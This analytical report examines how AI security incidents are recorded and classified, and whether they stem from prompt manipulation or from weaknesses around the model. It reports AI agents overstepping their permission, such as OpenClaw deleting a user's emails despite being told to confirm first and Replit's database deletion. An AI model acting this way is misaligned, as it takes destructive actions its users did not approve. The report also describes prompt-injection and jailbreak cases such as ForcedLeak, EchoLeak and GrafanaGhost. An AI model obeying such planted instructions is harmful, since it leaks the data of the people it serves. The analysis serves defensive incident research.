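| Case | What happened | Manipulation needed? | Weakness needed? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to help steal about 150 GB of tax and voter data | Probably (jailbreak) | Yes, in the agencies' systems | Attack on other organizations |
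| OpenClaw inbox | An agent deleted emails without asking its user | No | Yes (permission) | No attacker: model behavior and permission |
| Meta's internal agent | The agent exposed company data | None known | Yes (permission or configuration) | No attacker; no known misuse |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | Researchers found that an agent could use its default permissions to extract credentials | Unclear | Yes (permission) | Demonstration |
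| Claude Code source leak | Source code leaked, and a malware campaign followed | None known | Yes (probably data handling) | Weakness alone |
| Mercor | Attackers breached a data supplier through altered versions of LiteLLM | No | Yes (integration) | Weakness alone |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code | No | Yes (integration) | Weakness alone |
| GrafanaGhost | Hidden instructions could make an AI feature in Grafana, a monitoring tool, leak data | Yes | Yes (integration) | Demonstration |

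In the Mexican case, one operator compromised nine agencies over about two months, according to findings by the security company Gambit that Check Point summarizes. The operator reached patient files, electoral infrastructure and tax records. Investigators worked out what had happened only after they recovered material from the attacker's servers. Without it, the case might have been recorded as an ordinary breach.

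The OpenClaw case resembles the deletion of Replit's customer database. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw to recommend emails to delete or archive. She told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

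Meta's internal data leak is harder to classify. Meta gave it the second-highest severity on its internal scale, but Privacy Guides reports no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access. An employee said other security issues made the incident more serious. Those issues may have been ordinary permission failures, or the agent may have done something it shouldn't have, and the classification would depend on which mattered.

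A single supply chain attack can produce several entries in a list of incidents, as the breach at Mercor shows. Mercor supplies data to AI labs, and SC Media reports that the breach raised fears about the labs' training methods and contractors' personal information. Meta paused its work with the company. A compiler could list the breach as part of the LiteLLM compromise or as a separate incident, and could add an entry for every other company that installed the altered package.

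Manipulating the model was necessary in two of the eight cases (25%), the Mexican breach and GrafanaGhost, and possibly in a third, the Vertex AI attack. All eight involved a weakness outside the model. GrafanaGhost and Vertex AI have no known victims, and without them manipulation was necessary in one of six cases (17%), the Mexican breach. The data in that breach came from government systems, not an AI product. If it is excluded too, none of the remaining five cases is known to have involved manipulating a model.

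Five cases are too few to show that prompt manipulation is rare. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for zero out of five would extend to about 43%, which would not rule out Adversa AI's 35%. The share also depends on which incidents OWASP chose. Its list omits Cline, although the altered version of Cline came out on February 17, within the review period. Adding it would raise the share from zero to one in six.

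According to SC Media, OWASP concluded that attackers are exploiting identities, supply chains and the software that coordinates agents, not just the models. The eight cases fit this conclusion. Claw Times reports that OWASP also found prompt injection has become a practical way to leak company data. Only the GrafanaGhost case seems to support this directly, and it shows that the method works but not that criminals have used it successfully.

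Combining several of these reviews would not easily produce a better sample. OWASP's next review starts on April 1, but the previous one runs to April 11, so a case from those days could appear in both. The later review has six selected cases and again includes technical disclosures. By the third quarter, OWASP had switched to the 2026 version of its LLM risk list, so a change in the number of cases under a heading could partly reflect the new definitions.

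### An apparent conflict between two OWASP publications

In June 2026, OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Help Net Security covered it under the headline "Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production". Two months later, Infosecurity Magazine noted, OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its LLM risk list despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents.

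The article doesn't give a share of incidents, although its headline appears to claim one. Its main figure is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for agents. That figure counts the kinds of failure an injected prompt can contribute to, not how often each happens. For example, if 80 of 100 incidents fell in the other four categories and injected prompts started a quarter of the remaining 20, prompt injection would account for only 5% of incidents despite its link to six categories.

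The article's examples do not support the headline either. It opens with the LiteLLM compromise, where attackers got in through a doctored security scanner. Another example is postmark-mcp, a package for connecting AI agents to an email service, whose developer released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line that stole data. The Replit case involved no attacker. Attacks on two flaws in the coding tools Cursor and Codex could plausibly start with an injected prompt, but the article doesn't describe how an attacker would reach those flaws and names no victims.

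Other figures in the article depend as much on the attention projects get as on how dangerous they are. For example, 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents. The workflow tool n8n has 57 security advisories and Claude Code has 22, but these counts may partly reflect how many researchers examine each project and how openly its developers disclose flaws.

| | June report on agents | August list of LLM risks |
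|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems that act through tools | Models that are one component of an application |
| Unit behind the claim | Categories of risk | Individual records |
| Evidence | CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports | 6,639 sorted records, combined with a vote |
| Result for prompt injection | Linked to six of ten categories | First in the vote, outside the top ten on records |

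The difference in scope could also produce a real difference in results. Prompt injection can do more damage when a model has tools, so it may well cause a larger share of incidents among agents than among chatbots. Respan, an AI software vendor, notes that many real incidents are borderline cases between the two lists and that OWASP recommends reading both.

A fair comparison would apply the same tests to incidents from both groups. The June report may eventually make this easier because, according to Zenity's *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance*, it comes with a live tracker of incidents and exploits. For now, OWASP's review of early 2026 is the closest thing to a check. It includes several agents, and none of its confirmed failures of AI products is known to have started with an injected prompt.

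The word "drives" may be defensible in a weaker sense, because all current language models mix commands with data, so one planted instruction can affect many kinds of agent. But Help Net Security also describes a rule from Meta that addresses this problem from outside the model. Under the rule, an agent acting without human approval may combine at most two parts of the "lethal trifecta": private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. The rule is meant to prevent harm even when an injection succeeds.

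### The review of attacks that start with a prompt

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt and colleagues, lists 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. It covers only attacks that start with a prompt, so the share that involves manipulating the model is 100% and can't be applied to AI incidents in general.

Of these cases, 21 are from 2025 or January 2026. The attack moved between agents, users or applications in eight of those 21 (38%), three of the twelve from 2024 (25%) and none of the three from 2023. The researchers describe this as growth in what attackers can do, but the numbers are small. If one more of the twelve attacks in 2024 had moved this way, that year's share would have been 33%.

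Only two of these eight cases, ZombieAgent and AgentHopper, are described as copying or propagating malicious instructions. ZombieAgent targeted ChatGPT, and AgentHopper could spread through code repositories. The category also covers attacks that make an assistant use another program on the same device. In one example, a calendar invitation could make Google Assistant control smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom.

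The review does not separate demonstrations from attacks with victims. Its table puts "incidents" and "studies" under one heading and has no column for harm. The researchers name no victims when they discuss the 21 recent cases, and they repeatedly call the cases demonstrations or vulnerabilities. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, one of the 21. The best count from the review is therefore 21 attacks with no identified victim, most or all of them demonstrations. Someone may still have used the methods in a real attack.

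The dates also suggest that the review reflects the work of researchers. More than a third of the recent cases are from August 2025, the month of Black Hat and DEF CON, two conferences where security researchers present new attacks. Such a cluster would be less likely if criminals were behind most of the cases.

Brodt and colleagues describe an earlier case, Freysa, as the first real-world financial impact of this kind of attack. The $47,000 the player received was the prize in a game, so the case isn't an incident as defined here.

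The review is more useful for seeing how manipulation combines with other weaknesses. ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, needed both injected instructions and an outdated list of trusted sites. Instructions in a web form made an agent send out customer data. The system allowed data to go only to sites on the list, but one listed address had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5.

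The 21 recent cases are a different set from the "at least twenty-one" attacks in the paper's abstract, which are those with four or more stages. The breakdown by year gives 22 such attacks, 15 of them from 2025–2026, which probably explains the lower figure in the introduction.

### The AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS

The AI Incident Database covers much more than security, including accidents, false answers and deepfakes. Volunteers submit news reports about harm from AI, and editors group reports about the same event. The share of all its cases that come from either cause would mostly depend on how many cases involve security at all. A useful comparison of the two causes would therefore require separating out the security cases first, and some of those, such as EchoLeak, have no known victim.

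MITRE ATLAS is a catalog of ways to attack AI systems, run by the organization that maintains CWE. In February 2026, it described 84 techniques in 16 groups, according to Last Week in AI (2026). These figures don't measure how many attacks have happened. ATLAS also has case studies, which break an attack into steps and match each step to a technique. Some case studies are based on real attacks and others on exercises by researchers.

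No study appears to have sorted the security cases in either collection by whether they needed prompt manipulation, a weakness outside the model, or both. The ATLAS case studies would be the easier place to start because their steps are already written out. The much larger dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* also matches each entry to ATLAS, so a researcher could find candidates quickly.

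The techniques alone would not be enough to determine an incident's cause. An analyst could reasonably list a malicious prompt among the steps in the Amazon Q breach, although the prompt apparently never reached a model. Someone would still have to read each case and consider what would have happened without the prompt.

Entries that cover several events are also hard to classify. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) combines a login bypass, a method of planting malicious content in OpenClaw's logs, and bans by large companies in one entry with an AI-written summary. The login bypass is a weakness outside the model. The planted content could manipulate the model if the agent later reads its logs. The bans are a reaction to the risk, not a security failure. A coder would need to split the entry before applying either causal test, which would change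 the number of cases in the database.

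## Which incidents never reach the record

An incident is counted under the right cause only if somebody notices it, recognizes that it involved an AI product, traces it to a cause and discloses it. Somebody must then collect it for a list, database or survey and classify it correctly. Incidents can be lost at each step, and those that come from manipulating the model are probably not lost at the same rate as those that come from weaknesses in the system around it.

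### Noticing the incident

Suppose a planted letter makes the insurer's claims assistant email a customer's file to a stranger. The assistant uses its own account, the email tool works normally, and no program crashes. The insurer may never notice unless it logs what the model read and wrote, and somebody has a reason to look at the log.

An open database is easier to find, because it stays open until somebody closes it and any outsider scanning the internet can come across it. A software bug that shows people each other's chats also tends to become known, because users complain.

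Attacks through the system around a model can be harder to notice than manipulation of the model itself. The intruder at Salesloft had access to its GitHub account for months and later used valid tokens to take customers' data, whereas the manipulation that emptied Grok's wallet was obvious. But leaks that cause no visible disruption are probably the most likely incidents to go unnoticed, and an injected instruction is a good way to cause one.

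Automated monitoring misses many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study wasn't limited to security, and it could include only incidents that somebody eventually found. People can report problems they see, such as a wrong answer or an outage, but not a leak that stays hidden from them.

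Many companies don't know whether they have had an incident. In a survey by HiddenLayer (2026), 31% of IT and security leaders did not know whether their organization had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months. In Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report*, 54% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident, and another 24% suspected one but lacked the monitoring data to confirm it. Only 5% said their security tools could reliably distinguish legitimate AI activity from suspicious activity.

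By comparison, only 8% of the organizations in IBM's 2025 study were unsure whether they had had an AI incident. But every organization in that study had discovered a breach of some kind, so they had more reason to investigate. Check Point also uses a much broader definition. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, the term could mean "anything from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot", so some of Check Point's 24% may have suspected something other than a failure of an AI product.

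Neither survey shows which kind of incident companies miss more often. If they miss the same proportion of both, the number of incidents on record is too low, but each kind's share is still right.

### Recognizing AI and finding the cause

Once people notice an incident, they are more likely to overlook that AI was involved if nobody manipulated the model. A company that finds an injected prompt knows that a model was involved. If it finds a stolen token or an open database, it may report an ordinary breach without mentioning that the token belonged to a chatbot or that the database held chatbot conversations. A volunteer searching for AI incidents would then miss the case.

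Manipulation can also look like an ordinary breach. If a manipulated assistant sends out files through an employee's account, investigators may first suspect a stolen password. They can rule that out only with enough evidence to reconstruct what the assistant did.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigating an incident requires the prompts, the outside content the model read, any written reasoning it produced, its actions, and logs from the surrounding software. To reproduce the incident, investigators also need the same model version and settings. Public databases rarely contain any of this because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.

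AI companies may also delete the evidence before anyone looks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic by default kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored, except where the law required it. Short retention protects users' privacy, but it makes old injections hard to trace. The intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, five months before the thefts from Salesforce. If the intruder had used an injected prompt to get in, a 30-day log would no longer have contained that prompt by the time of the thefts.

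Investigators can often still check permissions and settings long after an incident. They may find that an assistant had access to far too many files, treat that as the explanation, and never learn that a planted instruction made the assistant use that access. The record would then list only the system weakness, although the incident also required manipulating the model.

The EchoLeak attack is well documented, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories don't contain the details that would show how and why Copilot complied. The available evidence is enough to classify the attack, but not to judge exactly how Copilot's defenses failed.

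### Disclosing, collecting and classifying

Companies also keep breaches quiet. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding a breach report for fear of backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure.

The 53% is a share of respondents, not of breaches. Of those surveyed, 31% did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year. If the 53% had all withheld reports of such breaches, they would make up more than three-quarters of the 69% who did know. That seems too high, so some respondents probably counted breaches that did not involve AI or that happened earlier.

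Whether a company has to disclose an incident often depends on the harm, as with Meta's notice about the hijacked Instagram accounts. An agent that pays a false invoice or deletes files may expose no personal data, so the company may not have to tell anyone outside the company.

Integration failures in published software are probably also disclosed more readily than injections, because customers have to update the software. An operator can quietly fix an injection on its own servers, and permission failures inside a single company can be just as easy to hide.

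The next step, collecting incidents, may over-represent manipulation of the model, because journalists and researchers like unusual attacks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same sources and share the limits of news reporting. Finding an incident in both is weak confirmation, since both may have relied on the same article.

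The overlap also rules out estimating how many incidents are missing from the number that two lists share. Suppose one list contains 50 incidents and a second contains 40, with 20 on both. The second list then contains 40% of the first list's incidents. If the lists were independent and every incident was equally likely to appear, the second list would also contain about 40% of all incidents, so the total would be about 100. But if both lists were compiled from the same newspapers, they would share more incidents than independent lists would, and the estimate would be too low. Incidents that never reached the news would be missing from both.

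People who want to report a problem themselves face other obstacles. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper didn't know what the options were or which one to use. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, which matters to an employee whose company wants to keep a breach quiet. The number of questions ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. Organizations that receive reports don't pass them on by default, so a report may never reach the database an analyst uses.

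Prompt injections that are recorded can still be classified under older software labels or labels that describe only the damage. These incidents remain in the total but count toward the wrong cause, so they need a different correction from missing incidents.

### Correcting a share for missing incidents

An analyst who knew how often each kind of incident reached the record could correct for the missing ones. Let *n_m* be the number of recorded incidents that needed manipulation, with or without another weakness, and *n_w* the number of other recorded incidents. Let *r_m* and *r_w* be the fractions of each kind that reach the record. Then:

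**Manipulation's true share = (n_m / r_m) / (n_m / r_m + n_w / r_w)**

Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the fraction that get recorded gives an estimate of how many happened. For example, if one in four manipulations is recorded and the record contains ten, the estimate is about 40.

Suppose the record contains 10 manipulations and 90 other incidents.

| How likely a manipulation is to reach the record, compared with other incidents | Actual manipulations per 90 other incidents | Manipulation's true share |
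|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| Equally likely | 10 | 10% |
| A third as likely | 30 | 25% |
| A ninth as likely | 90 | 50% |

No source measures these rates, so the percentages only show how far the same record could be from the real share. They are not estimates of that share.

For a given set of recorded incidents, manipulation's true share of all incidents depends only on the ratio between the rates at which the two kinds are recorded. If a record holds 10 manipulations and 90 other incidents, and the rates were 10% and 90%, then 100 of each occurred. If the rates were 1% and 9%, then 1,000 of each occurred, and the share is still 50%. Surveys showing that companies miss many incidents are therefore not enough to correct the share unless they also show that companies miss one kind more often.

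Small differences at each step can compound. If manipulations are 80% as likely as other incidents to get through each of the five steps before classification, they are about 33% (0.8⁵) as likely to reach the record, as the third row of the table shows. But not every difference makes manipulations less likely to be recorded. They may go unnoticed more often than other incidents and still attract more press coverage once somebody finds them.

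An analyst should correct wrong labels before applying the formula. If a review found that 10 of the 90 other incidents had needed manipulation, the record would contain 20 manipulations and 80 others. If manipulations were a third as likely to reach the record, their true share would be 60 out of 140, or 43%, instead of the 25% calculated from the original labels.

Planted tests, like those suggested for checking the defense effect, would measure how many injections a company's staff miss, but not how often the company would disclose a real incident. A company willing to run them probably also has better monitoring than most.

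### What inflates the count of manipulations

The record can also contain too many manipulations, because novel attacks get more publicity than familiar faults. Many of these attacks are demonstrations, but people often call them incidents. Ezell and colleagues title their case study "EchoLeak Incident", although they describe EchoLeak as a vulnerability that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Counting EchoLeak as a breach would add a manipulation with no known victim.

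Duplicates also distort the count. Longpre and colleagues explain that a flaw affecting several models may require a separate report to each developer, so one discovery can become several entries. Sidhu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether repeated failures, or harm from one model across many deployments, should count as one incident or many. Duplicate entries for the LiteLLM compromise could likewise inflate the count of system weaknesses.

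An analyst should remove such entries before correcting for missing incidents. In the example of 10 manipulations and 90 other incidents, suppose 6 of the manipulations are demonstrations and 30 of the others are flaws that nobody exploited. Removing them leaves 4 manipulations and 60 other incidents, so manipulation's recorded share falls from 10% to about 6%. If manipulations were a third as likely as other incidents to reach the record, the corrected share would be 12 out of 72, or about 17%. If they were a ninth as likely, it would be 36 out of 96, or 37.5%.

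Security companies also influence which problems get attention, and HiddenLayer and Check Point both benefit if customers worry about what they can't see. HiddenLayer is unclear about who provided its data. Its press release describes a survey of 250 leaders, while its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger group may include people outside the survey, but HiddenLayer doesn't explain the difference on the page.

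Commercial interests can also favor a focus on weaknesses outside the model. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems* that OWASP's Steve Wilson, who argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam.

### Shares and risk per deployment

Even a complete record could not show how likely an AI product is to have an incident. That also requires the number of products in use. Suppose these invented figures cover every deployment and every incident in two years:

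| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents that needed manipulation | 10 | 50 |
| Other incidents | 90 | 150 |
| Manipulation's share | 10% | 25% |
| Manipulations per 1,000 deployments | 10 | 5 |
| Other incidents per 1,000 deployments | 90 | 15 |

The risk of manipulation per deployment halves, but manipulation's share of incidents rises from 10% to 25% because the risk of other incidents falls faster.

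HiddenLayer's finding that about one in eight reported AI breaches involves agents has the same limitation. Agents could be breached more or less often than other AI products, depending on how many are deployed. Suppose 10 of 80 breaches across 1,000 deployments involve agents. If 50 of the deployments are agents, there is one breach for every five agents, compared with about one for every 14 other deployments. If 250 are agents, there is one for every 25 agents, compared with about one for every 11 other deployments.

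Check Point reports that 64% of organizations have agents in pilot or production, but we can't tell from this how many agents are in use, because one organization may run a single agent and another thousands. A useful count would also list agents that read outsiders' text separately from those that see only a company's own files, since outsiders have fewer ways to manipulate the second group.

### Who must report what

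Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues summarize the reporting duties in the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the reporting deadlines for software and other digital products sold in the EU.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What the rules cover about cause | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
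| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report | High-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later | Root cause in the 72-hour notice | September 11, 2026 |
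| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The definition covers harm and model behavior, not manipulation as such | January 1, 2026 |

In its draft guidance, the European Commission expected reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act to begin in August 2026. A later law, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

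Even after those dates, Article 73 would not cover many of the incidents discussed earlier, because a coding assistant or sales chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system and near misses don't count. The draft guidance explains how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident. Whether somebody manipulated the system is a different question, since it could cause serious harm because of a planted instruction, a wrong setting or an ordinary mistake.

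The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the accompanying code of practice called for reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. When they wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry out that analysis or what evidence to use.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to produce useful records soon. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must report the root cause within 72 hours, and this duty also covers older products still on the market. Because 72 hours may be too short to find an injected prompt, the final report could be more reliable than the 72-hour one. Manufacturers must file through a platform that, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, passes the information to the appropriate authorities. Outside researchers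 would still need those authorities to publish totals by cause.

Constantin points out that the act covers products, not how customers deploy agents. If a company gives a sound product far too much access, the resulting incident may not be reportable. The new records could therefore capture integration failures better than permission failures. They will capture prompt injection well only if manufacturers treat it as a vulnerability in their product, and Thacker and Miessler disagree about whether it is one. Manufacturers who agree with Thacker may report the faulty check around the model without mentioning the prompt.

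California's law is aimed at much more serious events. Its "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Cline, Grok wallet and Drift incidents would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq (April 2026). It is therefore also unlikely to add many ordinary breaches to the record.

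### Proposals for a common format

A shared form would make reports easier to combine. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, includes categories such as intentional misuse and human error, and has room to describe failures in the data, model or wider system. A report can therefore name more than one cause, but two people could still classify the same prompt injection differently, one as misuse and the other as a model failure.

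Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. The reporter describes what the system did in one section and gives suspected causes in another. The reporter can tick several factors, including the model, the system, its deployment and user behavior, or choose "unknown". Later reports about the same incident share an identification number, so investigators can update the cause without creating a duplicate. The template has no box for prompt injection, so an analyst would have to find it in the written description.

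FLARE-AI mainly addresses reports that stay with one organization. A person fills in one form, and the system produces a machine-readable report that it can send to several developers, coordinators and databases. The form separates incidents from flaws that have not caused harm. This could keep demonstrations out of incident counts if each database preserves the distinction and detects duplicate reports.

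*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an insurance proposal, comes closest to the two causal tests. It suggests recording which layers of a system were involved, such as the prompt, model, tools, identity or workflow, along with what evidence is available and what is still needed. An analyst could list the prompt, tools and identity for Cline instead of having to choose one. But a layer can be involved without being necessary, like the malicious prompt in Amazon Q, so the form would also need a separate field for each test, with "unknown" as a possible answer.
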